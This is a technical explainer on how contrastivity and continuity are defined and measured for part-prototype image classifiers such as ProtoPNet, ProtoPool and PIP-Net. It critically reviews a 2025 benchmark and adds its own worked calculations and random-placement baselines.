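# Contrastivity and continuity as measures of part-based and concept-based explanations

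## What does a part-based explanation consist of?

Researchers use contrastivity and continuity to judge the explanations that a machine-learning model gives for its decisions. Contrastivity is how well an explanation discriminates. If a model justifies its answer by several parts of an image, those parts should differ from one another. Continuity is how consistently similar inputs receive similar explanations. When continuity is high, a little noise or a brighter exposure does not change the reasons given.

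Researchers have applied both properties to part-prototype networks, which classify an image by how strongly it contains certain learned parts, or prototypes. A prototype might correspond to the crown of a woodpecker or the headlight of a car. Training images are labeled only by class, so the network learns these parts without labels for them. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) made the approach popular with a network named ProtoPNet. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared ProtoPNet with two successors, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. All three share one pipeline, which is easiest to follow on a single photograph.

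### One photograph, from pixels to class

The photograph shows a red-bellied woodpecker and comes from CUB-200-2011, a standard dataset of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet receives it as a 224 by 224 pixel image. The backbone, a deep convolutional network, turns the image into a feature map, a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each cell corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square of the image. The 49 vectors are points in an embedding space, where vectors for similar-looking patches should lie close together.

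Each prototype is a vector of the same length and in the same space as the cell vectors. ProtoPNet has ten for every species, 2,000 in all. It measures the distance from a prototype to each of the 49 cell vectors and converts the distances into similarities, which gives a 7 by 7 similarity map. It keeps only the highest value in the map as the prototype's similarity score, which measures how strongly the part is present somewhere in the picture.

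The last layer multiplies each score by a class weight and adds up the products. Chen and colleagues print part of the sum for the woodpecker, with a related species, the red-cockaded woodpecker, for comparison:

| Prototype | Similarity score | Class weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, first (head) | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied, second (wing) | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied, third | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
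| Red-cockaded, first | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded, second | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded, third | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

With the remaining rows included, the red-bellied woodpecker has a total of 32.736 points and the red-cockaded woodpecker has 16.886. The network assigns the photograph to the species with the highest total, so it correctly classifies the bird as a red-bellied woodpecker.

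A grid of 49 numbers doesn't clearly show a user which part of the bird produced the 7.669 points, so ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity map to the size of the photograph by interpolation and lays it over the bird as a heat map. This is the simplest kind of saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels considered responsible for a score. To show the prototype, the program does the same with the training image the prototype comes from, then crops the smallest rectangle that contains all pixels at or above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map. The user sees two crops side by side, with a score between them.

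### From scores to class, and from scores to picture

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model used. The step from scores to class is faithful by construction, because the 7.669 points for the head are a term in the sum that produced the answer, not a later estimate of how much the head mattered. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) therefore treat the correctness of the reasoning as guaranteed by design, and name the visualisation of the prototypes as the one part of the explanation without this guarantee.

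The guarantee starts at the scores, so how the backbone turned pixels into 49 vectors remains as opaque as in any other deep network. It also covers the whole sum, whereas a user normally sees only a few rows of it. The three red-bellied rows in the table add up to 16.929 points, about 52% of that species' total. They exceed the red-cockaded woodpecker's full total by 0.043, but that does not show that they exceed the totals of the other 198 species. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a procedure that adds prototypes to the list, strongest first, until the listed scores guarantee the class whatever values the unlisted ones could still take. The number of prototypes required is not known in advance.

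Nothing guarantees that the picture shows which pixels produced the scores. Enlarging the similarity map assumes that each cell of the feature map describes the square of pixels beneath it. But every convolutional layer mixes in information from neighbouring positions, so a cell's vector can depend on a much larger area, as *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) points out. In an example from *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), removing the highlighted pixels hardly changed the score. *This looks more like that* (2021) proposes Prototypical Relevance Propagation instead, which passes the similarity score backwards through the layers of the trained network to give each pixel a share. Schlinge and colleagues use this method for all three models. Unlike interpolation, it takes the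 network's weights into account, but it is still a separate procedure run after the decision.

### Distance and overlap

Part-prototype networks, and the scores for judging them, use two measures of distance between vectors. One is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. For the vectors a = (1, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 1), the Euclidean distance is 1 from a to b and √2, or about 1.41, from a to c.

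Cosine distance compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors p and q it is 1 − (p·q)/(‖p‖‖q‖), one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The vectors a and c are at a right angle, so their cosine distance is 1; the angle between a and b is 45 degrees, so their distance is 0.29. The cosine distance between a and (3, 0) is 0, although their Euclidean distance is 2. The measure ranges from 0 to 2, but it cannot exceed 1 when no entry is negative, as is the case for the features of both the original ProtoPNet and PIP-Net.

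As Soria and colleagues note, cosine distance is not a true metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. For the three vectors, the distances from a to b and from b to c add up to 0.59, less than the direct distance of 1. Two prototypes that both lie close to a third are still close to each other, because the angles obey the inequality, but their distance can exceed the sum of the other two. If each is at a cosine distance of 0.01 from the third, they can be almost 0.04 apart. A more practical problem is that ProtoPNet and ProtoPool learn by Euclidean distance, while Schlinge and colleagues compare the resulting prototypes by cosine distance. Two prototypes that differ only in length therefore count as identical in the measurement, even though the network treats them as distinct.

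The usual measure of how much two regions overlap is intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two prototypes each respond strongly in four cells of the feature map, and two of those cells are the same. Together they cover six cells, so the value is 2/6, or 0.33. Identical regions give 1 and regions without overlap give 0. Subtracting the value from 1 gives a measure of difference. The same calculation works just as well on boxes drawn in a photograph.

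### ProtoPNet: parts that belong to one class

In ProtoPNet, every prototype belongs to a single class. If d is the squared Euclidean distance between a prototype and a cell vector, their similarity is log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the value finite when d is zero. With the natural logarithm, squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of 0.69, 2.40 and 4.62. If ε is 0.0001, no similarity can exceed 9.21. The function magnifies differences among very close matches. The woodpecker's best head match, at 6.499, corresponds to a squared distance of roughly 0.0015, and the best red-cockaded match, at 2.452, to roughly 0.094. A sixtyfold difference in squared distance becomes a 2.7-fold difference in score.

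Training has three stages. In the first, the program adjusts the backbone and the prototypes while the class weights stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. It minimises the ordinary classification error (cross-entropy) plus two further terms, each with its own weighting factor:

- cluster loss = the average, over training images, of the smallest ‖z − p‖² between any cell vector z of the image and any prototype p of the image's own class
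- separation loss = minus the average, over training images, of the smallest ‖z − p‖² between any cell vector z and any prototype p of another class

For a training picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, the cluster loss finds the best match between the picture's 49 cells and the species' ten prototypes and pulls that pair together. The separation loss finds the best match with the 1,990 prototypes of other species and, because of its minus sign, pushes that pair apart. Neither term compares one prototype with another, so all ten prototypes of a species could represent the head without raising either loss. Contrastivity scores should show, among other things, whether this happens in practice.

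The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training image of its class, so that the prototype is identical to a real patch that a user can look at. This could change the model's predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. The lead this guarantee requires is large, at least 20 × log 2 (about 13.9 points) with ten prototypes per class.

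The third stage adjusts only the class weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights between a prototype and classes other than its own towards zero. This is meant to avoid reasoning such as "this is a woodpecker because it does not look like a gull". Schlinge and colleagues start these weights at 0 instead of −0.5 because they could not otherwise reach the intended sparsity.

Some prototypes end up representing background such as sky or foliage. Chen and colleagues observed that the training patches nearest to such prototypes tend to come from many different classes, and they use this as a criterion for pruning. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adopts their settings, removing a prototype if fewer than three of its six nearest training patches come from its own class.

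### ProtoPool: parts that classes share

Many bird species have yellow feathers, and ProtoPNet needs a separate yellow-feather prototype for each of them. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, which lets classes share prototypes. The network keeps one common pool, of 202 prototypes for the bird pictures, and gives each class up to ten slots to fill from it. With ten slots each, the 200 species have 2,000 slots to fill from 202 prototypes, so they have to share. The Prothonotary Warbler and the Wilson Warbler, for instance, share several yellow-feather prototypes but have separate ones for head and wings.

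The network learns which prototype goes into each slot. Every slot starts with a nearly even probability distribution over the pool, about 0.005 for each prototype. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to these values and sharpens them as a temperature parameter falls, until one prototype holds almost all the probability. At test time, any probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and the rest become 0. An orthogonality loss, the sum of the cosine similarities between the slots of a class, keeps the same prototype from filling two of them. This loss compares the slots' probability distributions, not the prototype vectors, so two prototypes that are near copies of each other could still fill two slots without raising the loss.

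ProtoPool keeps ProtoPNet's similarity formula, cluster and separation losses, and projection step, except that a prototype may move to a patch from any class that uses it. ProtoPNet scores a prototype by the maximum of its similarity map, while ProtoPool subtracts the map's mean from that maximum. In an example from Rymarczyk and colleagues, a prototype for black-and-white striped wings has a maximum of 6.10 and a mean of 0.52, so it scores 5.58. A prototype for green foliage that matched every cell at 6.10 would score 0. Subtracting the mean favours parts that occupy a small area. It also lets the training signal reach all 49 cells, whereas with the maximum alone the signal reaches only the best-matching cell.

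### PIP-Net: channels as parts

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, drops prototype vectors. A backbone outputs a stack of grids, called channels, one for each position in the cell vectors. PIP-Net treats each channel as a prototype and uses it directly as that prototype's similarity map, without computing a distance.

The network applies a softmax across the channels in each cell, which turns the cell's values into positive shares that add up to 1. For example, raw values of 4, 1 and 0 in three channels become about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A high share for one channel leaves little for the others in that cell, which directly affects any score for location. Each channel's maximum over the grid is its similarity score, or presence score, which lies between 0 and 1.

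Nauta and colleagues object that the losses in earlier designs rely on class labels alone. If the children in a set of drawings are happy whenever there is a sun or a dog, a single prototype representing both would satisfy such a loss, though no person would call a sun and a dog similar. PIP-Net therefore begins by training its prototypes without labels, on two altered views of each image. According to *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), a first random operation shifts, rotates or shears the image, and then two independent operations alter properties such as brightness, sharpness, hue or contrast. A slight random crop adds more variation, but a given cell still covers roughly the same pixels in both views.

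The alignment loss is the average of −log(z′·z″) over all cells, where z′ and z″ are the shares in corresponding cells of the two views. If both views assign a cell wholly to the same channel, the product is 1 and the loss is 0. If both split it evenly between the same two channels, the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the views agree perfectly. Minimizing the loss therefore favors assignments that are concentrated on one channel as well as consistent between views.

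A network could satisfy it by assigning every cell of every image to one channel. The tanh loss prevents this. For each channel, it sums the presence scores over a batch of images, applies tanh, which levels off at 1, and takes the negative logarithm. It then averages the results over all channels. A channel whose scores sum to 0.01 contributes 4.6, a sum of 1 contributes 0.27, and a sum of 3 contributes almost nothing. To keep the loss low, each prototype has to appear somewhere in the batch, but one that appears only rarely adds little to the loss.

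The whole network then trains with an added classification loss. The class weights cannot be negative, so each part can only add evidence for a class, and weights below 0.001 become zero. A class total is again a sum of scores times weights. An image with none of the known parts gets totals near zero for all classes, which a user can take as an abstention.

Schlinge and colleagues built all three designs on the same backbone, the 50-layer network ResNet-50, with a feature map of 7 by 7 cells. PIP-Net's inventors had used a finer grid of 28 by 28 cells with that backbone. On the bird pictures, ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes, ProtoPool has 205, and PIP-Net has 2,048 channels. The scores also use different scales. A PIP-Net score cannot exceed 1, while a ProtoPNet score of 6 is not unusual.

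## What do contrastivity and continuity mean, and how did they become measurements?

Contrastivity and continuity come from a general list of properties that a good explanation should have. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) compiled the list in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and used it to review 361 papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method, about a third supported it only with individual examples that looked reasonable. Judging an explanation by whether it looks reasonable can be misleading. One well-known flawed classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, so a heat map that highlights the snow looks like a poor explanation even though it correctly shows how the classifier works.

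Nauta and colleagues therefore split the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, which they call the Co-12:

| Property | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How truthfully the explanation reflects the model |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
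| Contrastivity | How well it discriminates between this outcome and others |
| Covariate complexity | How understandable its features are |
| Compactness | How short it is |
| Composition | How it is organised and presented |
| Confidence | Whether it includes accurate probabilities |
| Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| Coherence | How well it agrees with prior knowledge |
| Controllability | Whether the user can influence it |

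Correctness, also called faithfulness, is a separate property from contrastivity and continuity, so an explanation can do well on those two and still misrepresent what the model did.

### Continuity

Let f be the model, e the explanation, x an image and x′ a slightly altered copy. Continuity means that if f(x) and f(x′) are nearly the same, e(x) and e(x′) should be nearly the same too. An alteration that changes the model's answer ought to change the explanation as well, so Nauta and colleagues advise checking the model's output before comparing explanations.

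Most researchers test continuity by adding a little noise to an input and comparing the explanations before and after. For heat maps, they can use a structural similarity index. For ranked lists, they can count how many of the top entries remain. If an explanation names five prototypes and four of them are still in the top five after the noise is added, the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8.

This meaning has hardly changed since. *EXCODER* (2026), on explanations of time-series classifiers, still tests continuity as stability under slight variations of the input. Nauta and Seifert apply it in the same way to part-prototype networks and keep the condition that the classification stays the same. Schlinge and colleagues alter the noise, sharpness, brightness and colour of a photograph and track the prototypes' responses. They report the change in the class output as a separate score, but do not describe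 excluding images whose predicted class changed. Some of the instability they measure may therefore be an appropriate response to a change in the predicted class.

Continuity is easy to achieve on its own. A method that returned the same picture for every input would be perfectly continuous but would give the user no information.

### Contrastivity between classes

Contrastivity rules out that kind of explanation. In their survey, Nauta and colleagues trace the idea to Miller, who argued that a good explanation says why one event happened instead of another. A birdwatcher who asks why the model answered "red-bellied woodpecker" usually wants to know why it did not answer "red-cockaded woodpecker".

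For heat maps, researchers turned this into a test called target sensitivity. They take one photograph, produce a heat map for each of two classes and measure the difference. Suppose a picture has four pixels. If the map for one class is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and the map for the other is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), the absolute differences add up to 1.6. If the two maps are identical, the sum is 0, and they cannot explain why the model chose one class over the other. As evidence that this failure occurs, Nauta and colleagues cite a proof by Sixt and colleagues that some methods converge to maps that ignore the class, and a demonstration by Adebayo and colleagues that saliency maps can closely resemble the output of a simple edge detector.

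The survey lists two other main tests of contrastivity. In one, a second model has to predict the class from the explanation alone. In the other, researchers retrain the original model on randomly shuffled labels and check that its explanations change. These tests and target sensitivity all concern the link between an explanation and a class, and none of them compares the parts of a single explanation with one another. The survey lists a measure of overlap between parts, called redundancy, under compactness instead.

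### From classes to prototypes

Nauta and Seifert argued that part-prototype networks are contrastive by design. In these networks, the explanation is also the computation that produces the classification, so a different classification must have a different explanation.

The argument is sound, but the difference it guarantees may be hard for a user to see. Suppose a photograph scores 20 points for the red-bellied woodpecker and 19 for the red-cockaded, and each total comes from ten prototypes that all respond to the head. The two explanations differ because they involve different prototypes, but a user would see twenty crops of the same head.

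Nauta and Seifert suggested comparing where in an image the network finds different prototypes. A prototype for a red beak should respond at a different place from one for a long tail, and this difference could be averaged over all test images. Nauta and Seifert presented the measure as a form of target sensitivity, although the original test compared classes rather than prototypes. If both prototypes belong to the same species, a low value means that they respond at about the same place, which is closer to redundancy than to a failure to tell species apart.

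They also proposed testing whether a separate classifier could recover the class from the prototypes' similarity scores, which would have stayed closer to the original meaning. A small user study in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* ran a similar test with people. Participants who saw a set of ProtoPNet's prototypes named the right class 98% of the time, compared with 55% for ProtoTree, a related network that arranges shared prototypes in a decision tree. ProtoPNet has an advantage here because each of its prototypes belongs to one class. Still, a network can do very well on contrastivity between classes and poorly on contrastivity between prototypes, as ProtoPNet does in the measurements by Schlinge and colleagues.

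Schlinge and colleagues define contrastivity through differences between prototypes and measure it in seven ways. Two measures compare where prototypes respond, four compare vectors by cosine distance, and the last is the entropy of each prototype's scores. The two location measures compare the responses of two prototypes on one image, and a large shift is good. The researchers also use them to measure continuity by comparing one prototype's response on two versions of an image, in which case a small shift is good.

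The same change of meaning occurred elsewhere. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, introduced ProtoScore, a benchmark for networks whose prototypes are whole examples, such as a complete heartbeat recording. They too begin with the ability to distinguish classes and the claim that it is built in, and they too end up measuring how far apart the prototypes are. For M prototypes p₁ to p_M and N inputs x, their two scores are:

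- contrastivity = the average of ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ over all pairs of different prototypes
- continuity = exp(−average of ‖p(x) − p(x′)‖ over all inputs), where p(x) is the prototype nearest to x and x′ is x with noise added

Moving prototypes farther apart raises contrastivity but lowers continuity if noise makes some inputs switch prototypes. Suppose 5% of inputs switch. If the prototypes are 0.4 apart, the average in the exponent is 0.02 and continuity is 0.98. If they are 4 apart, the average is 0.2 and continuity drops to 0.82, although just as many inputs switched. If all prototypes were at the same point, continuity would be a perfect 1 and contrastivity would be 0.

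A model with higher contrastivity is not necessarily better. Monke and colleagues compared five models that used the same prototype method on heartbeat recordings. The model with the highest validation error scored 0.69 for correctness and 0.43 for contrastivity. The model with the lowest error scored 0.88 for correctness but only 0.30 for contrastivity, because its prototypes were closer together. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason not to treat distance between prototypes as good in itself.

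### From low contrast to generic colours and shapes

Schlinge and colleagues draw far-reaching conclusions from such differences. In their ProtoPNet models, the prototypes respond at similar places, and the prototype vectors lie close together, as do the feature vectors nearest to them. They take this as a sign that the embedding space is "not disentangled", meaning that the features hold similar information when they should represent distinct parts of the object. They then infer that the backbone mainly encodes generic shape and colour. For PIP-Net, they infer from near-perfect contrast in location that the feature extraction is disentangled, and therefore that the prototypes stand for distinct, meaningful properties.

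The first step is plausible, since two prototypes that respond in the same cell and have nearly the same vector probably carry much the same information. But we cannot tell from the measurements what that information is. Suppose a network's prototypes detect only red, yellow and black. On a bird with a red crown, a yellow breast and black wings, they would respond in three different places, and their vectors could be at right angles. Contrast would be excellent even though the network had learned only colour. The upper and lower halves of a beak are meaningful parts, but they could easily fall into the same cell and have similar vectors.

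Testing the last step would require examining what the prototypes respond to. Nauta and Seifert describe a method that measures how much hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation each contribute to a prototype's similarity score. Another option is to compare prototypes with parts that people have marked in the images. Schlinge and colleagues did this with the bird pictures and found generally low agreement for all the models, including PIP-Net.

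### Three meanings of "disentangled"

Researchers use "disentangled" for several different things, which is part of the difficulty. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes*, prototypes are semantically disentangled if each represents a distinctly different unit. The test was visual inspection, so "disentangled" here means having no visual duplicates. Many of ProtoPNet's prototypes turned out to be redundant, and Nauta and Seifert cite a separate count of more than 200 that are identical or visually similar.

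Schlinge and colleagues call an embedding space contrastive when different prototypes carry different information. Their evidence is mostly that the prototype vectors are far apart.

A stricter sense requires each dimension of a representation to correspond to exactly one concept that people recognise, such as the colour of an object or a smile on a face. Nauta and colleagues place it under covariate complexity. Researchers can test it with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It should be high between a dimension and one concept, and zero between that dimension and all other concepts. The counterpart for prototypes is purity, the extent to which a prototype's best-matching patches all show the same part. PIP-Net's reported purity on the bird pictures was up to 93%, based on the ten best-matching patches for each prototype.

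A set of prototypes can be disentangled in one of these senses and not in another. A prototype that responds to both suns and dogs mixes two concepts, even if it has no visual duplicate and lies far from all other prototypes. Two copies of a beak detector each represent a single concept, but the distance between them is 0. Crops that look alike to a person can also be far apart in the embedding space. Nauta and Seifert report an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues in which noise too faint for people to notice drastically lowered ProtoPNet's similarity scores. Large distances between vectors are therefore weak evidence that people would find the prototypes different, and weaker evidence that each one has a clear meaning.

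### How Schlinge and colleagues set up their comparison

Schlinge and colleagues published their comparison in the journal *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz* in 2025. They tested the three designs and a pruned version of ProtoPNet on 22 metrics, 13 of them new. Their later version shows most of the results in normalised charts instead of the first preprint's tables of raw values.

They used four datasets. Two of them, CUB-200 (pictures of birds) and Cars196 (16,185 pictures of 196 car models), require fine distinctions, and the researchers cropped the pictures in both to the object. From NICO they took 12,980 pictures of ten kinds of animal and split them by colour so that the backgrounds in the test pictures differ from those in the training pictures. AwA2 contains 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, and the task was to predict which of 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, apply to the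 animal.

The shared ResNet-50 backbone was already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The researchers kept 30% of each dataset for testing. They split the rest into four folds and trained every model four times, each time holding out a different fold for validation.

The scores for prototype quality cover only the five most strongly activated prototypes in each image, since a user would see only a few. On the bird pictures, an average of about 68 of PIP-Net's prototypes exceed a tenth of the highest score in the image, compared with about 1,348 of ProtoPNet's. Five prototypes therefore represent far less of what goes into ProtoPNet's decision than of what goes into PIP-Net's.

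The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over the four runs, with standard deviations:

| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet, pruned | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 70.18 ± 1.32 | 69.12 ± 1.81 | 67.33 ± 0.24 | 74.00 ± 0.64 |
| Cars196 | 82.60 ± 1.07 | 81.77 ± 0.55 | 83.25 ± 0.57 | 85.78 ± 0.33 |
| NICO | 90.04 ± 1.30 | 90.19 ± 1.15 | 89.89 ± 0.92 | 91.40 ± 0.28 |
| AwA2 | 43.86 ± 3.01 | 40.61 ± 8.45 | 46.33 ± 6.45 | 62.41 ± 2.72 |

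PIP-Net is the most accurate on every dataset, though only narrowly on NICO. Accuracy on AwA2 is low, probably because a picture counts as correct only if all 49 attributes are right. The F1 score, which balances missed attributes against false ones, is above 91% for every model on AwA2.

Pruning removed about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes and lowered accuracy by 1.06 percentage points. Schlinge and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the removed prototypes, which presumably represented background, still affected the model's decisions. But the drop is smaller than the spread between runs, and on NICO the pruned model did slightly better than the original.

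Schlinge and colleagues warn that their training differs from the original procedures and that they expected some loss of performance. On the birds and cars, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool scored 5–10% below the originally reported accuracies. They say this is probably because the prototype vectors had 128 numbers instead of 256, and because the cluster and separation losses didn't account for unequal class sizes. PIP-Net scored 8% below its reported accuracy, which they attribute mainly to the coarser feature map. They say they wanted to find out whether the interpretable properties hold under such suboptimal conditions.

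This affects how much we can infer about a design from a low contrastivity score. The researchers kept the original weights for the cluster and separation losses even though they halved the length of the vectors. They tuned the learning rates for each model and dataset, but they did not test whether other loss weights would have moved ProtoPNet's prototypes further apart.

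## Do different prototypes respond at different places in the image?

ProtoPNet's training does not prevent a species' prototypes from all responding to the bird's head, so a user may see one part presented as five separate reasons. Zhu, Fan and colleagues write in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes "usually focus on repetitive and redundant concepts". Location contrast, which measures how far apart different prototypes respond in the same photograph, is the most direct test for this duplication.

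### Two measures of location

Schlinge and colleagues measure location contrast on the similarity maps. For two prototypes and one image, they calculate:

- PLC (prototype location change) = the Manhattan distance between the highest cell of one map and the highest cell of the other
- PALC (prototype activation location change) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of cells that exceed 0.5 after each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1

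Manhattan distance counts steps along rows and columns, so a diagonal neighbour is two steps away. PALC is one minus the intersection over union, so it is 100% when the two patterns share no cell. Both names contain "change" because the same formulas also measure continuity.

Here are two made-up maps on a 3 by 3 grid:

| | Prototype A | Prototype B |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 8, 5, 1 | 1, 4, 2 |
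| Middle row | 5, 2, 0 | 1, 5, 4 |
| Bottom row | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

A peaks in the top left corner and B peaks in the centre, one row down and one column across, so PLC is 2, out of a maximum of 4 on this grid. For PALC, A's values run from 0 to 8, so we count its cells above 4, the 8 and the two 5s. B's values run from 1 to 5, so we count its cells above 3, the 5 and the two 4s. The two patterns share one cell, in the middle of the top row, and together cover five, so PALC is 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

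The rescaling uses each map's own range. A prototype that matches every cell almost equally well, with values between 6.00 and 6.02, therefore still gets a peak and a pattern, made up of the cells above 6.01. Both measures locate a prototype's strongest response even when the prototype responds nearly everywhere.

### The scores on birds, cars and animals

For the five strongest prototypes in each image, the average scores over the four runs are:

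| Measure and dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC, CUB-200 | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 3.99 ± 0.06 |
| PLC, Cars196 | 2.02 ± 0.15 | 1.69 ± 0.88 | 4.00 ± 0.04 |
| PLC, NICO | 1.56 ± 0.27 | 1.46 ± 0.10 | 3.86 ± 0.05 |
| PALC (%), CUB-200 | 39.83 ± 2.08 | 15.60 ± 2.51 | 100.00 ± 0.00 |
| PALC (%), Cars196 | 59.82 ± 3.26 | 40.94 ± 21.70 | 100.00 ± 0.00 |
| PALC (%), NICO | 45.71 ± 7.30 | 34.37 ± 4.21 | 100.00 ± 0.00 |

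Pruning ProtoPNet makes almost no difference. It never changes PLC by more than 0.08 cells or PALC by more than 1.5 percentage points.

ProtoPool has the lowest contrast on all three datasets. On the birds, the average distance between peaks is 0.71. Peaks in different cells are at least 1 apart, so at least 29% of the pairs of prototypes must peak in the same cell. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that ProtoPool's scoring rule, which subtracts the mean of a similarity map from its maximum, failed to prevent overlapping patterns. But the rule applies to each prototype separately, so two prototypes can both satisfy it by responding in the same small area.

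Different arrangements of the five prototypes can also give the same average over pairs. Suppose four of them have identical patterns and the fifth responds somewhere else entirely, so the user sees two distinct parts, one of them four times. Of the ten pairs, six have a PALC of 0 and four have 100%, so the average is 40%, almost exactly ProtoPNet's score on the birds. Five patterns of equal size that each share 75% of their area with every other would also average 40%, because the shared area is then 0.75/1.25, or 60%, of the area that two of them cover together. The user would then see five overlapping versions of one region.

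The fourth dataset, AwA2, is an exception to ProtoPNet's weak location contrast. ProtoPNet reaches a PLC of 3.86 ± 0.44 and a PALC of 85.06% ± 2.72 there, with peaks as far apart as PIP-Net's are on NICO. PIP-Net still has the highest scores on AwA2, while ProtoPool combines a PLC of 2.87 with a PALC of only 23%. That combination requires broad patterns, which can overlap heavily even when their peaks are several cells apart.

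The difference may depend on which prototypes end up in the top five. On NICO, ProtoPNet has five prototypes for each of ten kinds of animal, so the top five in a picture may well all belong to one animal. On AwA2, it has 490 prototypes for 49 attributes, and one picture shows many attributes at once. The top five could then include prototypes for stripes and for a tail, which respond in different places. If this explanation is right, ProtoPNet's low scores on the other datasets mainly reflect duplication within a class. Schlinge and colleagues do not test this explanation, and a simpler possibility is that the peaks on AwA2 are scattered roughly at random.

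### What random placement would score

To judge that possibility, we need to know what score random placement would give. The following calculation uses only the size of the grid and does not come from Schlinge and colleagues.

Suppose each prototype peaks in a random cell of the 7 by 7 grid, independently of the others. Two such cells have 49 equally likely combinations of rows. The distances between the rows add up to 112 over these combinations, so the average is 112/49, or about 2.29. The columns give the same average, so the expected PLC is 224/49, or about 4.57. The maximum distance, between opposite corners, is 12.

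No model in the comparison reaches 4.57 in the figures above. PIP-Net's 3.99 on the birds, the best score on that dataset, is lower than random placement would give. This is not a defect. The pictures show a bird roughly in the middle, and prototypes that respond to the bird can't use the whole grid. A smaller region gives a lower average:

| Region in which peaks fall at random | Average PLC |
|---|---|
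| 2 by 2 cells | 1.00 |
| 3 by 3 cells | 1.78 |
| 4 by 4 cells | 2.50 |
| 5 by 5 cells | 3.20 |
| 6 by 6 cells | 3.89 |
| 7 by 7 cells | 4.57 |

On the birds, PIP-Net's peaks are about as spread out as random points in a 6 by 6 region. ProtoPNet's peaks are about as spread out as random points in a region slightly larger than 3 by 3, and ProtoPool's are closer together than random points in a 2 by 2 region.

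A high PALC is even easier to get by chance. If each pattern is a single random cell, two patterns coincide once in 49 times, so the expected PALC is 48/49, or 98%. Larger patterns score lower. If each covers a random share r of the map, two patterns share about r² of it and together cover about 2r − r², so PALC is about 1 − r/(2 − r). That is 86% for patterns that cover a quarter of the map, 67% for half and 40% for three quarters. ProtoPNet's 40% on the birds could therefore come from very broad patterns, from patterns in the same place, or from both. Its low PLC suggests that shared location is at least part of the reason.

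Location contrast is more informative when it is low. Scores far below chance, such as ProtoPool's on the birds, are good evidence that several prototypes respond to the same spot. A high score rules out this duplication within one image, but prototypes that respond at random would also score high.

### Why PIP-Net's patterns hardly ever overlap

PIP-Net has a perfect PALC on the birds, the cars and NICO, with no variation between runs. This is because the softmax makes the shares of all channels in a cell add up to 1.

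Suppose two prototypes each have a presence score of 1. A cell would belong to both patterns only if each prototype had a share of more than 0.5 in it, which is impossible because the softmax makes the shares in a cell add up to 1. With presence scores of 0.9, the cut-off falls to 0.45, and a cell split evenly between the two prototypes would count for both. With scores of 0.3, the cut-off is 0.15 and overlap would be easy. So the softmax alone does not guarantee a PALC of 100%. The network must also assign cells almost wholly to one prototype, which PIP-Net's alignment loss rewards.

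ProtoPNet has no such limit. A cell can match any number of prototypes perfectly if the prototypes are identical. Soria and colleagues use the triangle inequality to show that a cell's distances to two prototypes can't differ by more than the distance between the prototypes. If two prototypes are 0.01 apart and a cell is 0.1 from the first, it is between 0.09 and 0.11 from the second. With ProtoPNet's formula, the first similarity is about 4.6 and the second is between 4.4 and 4.8. Near-duplicate prototypes must therefore have similar maps, and PALC can detect these prototypes.

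In PIP-Net, near-duplicates would compete for the cell instead. If two channels had both learned to detect a red beak, the first might respond at the beak's cell in some photographs and the second in others. They would never overlap, so PALC would stay at 100% despite the duplication. A part that occurs twice can hide duplication even within one image. On a car, one channel might respond to the front wheel and the other to the rear wheel, which would raise PLC as well.

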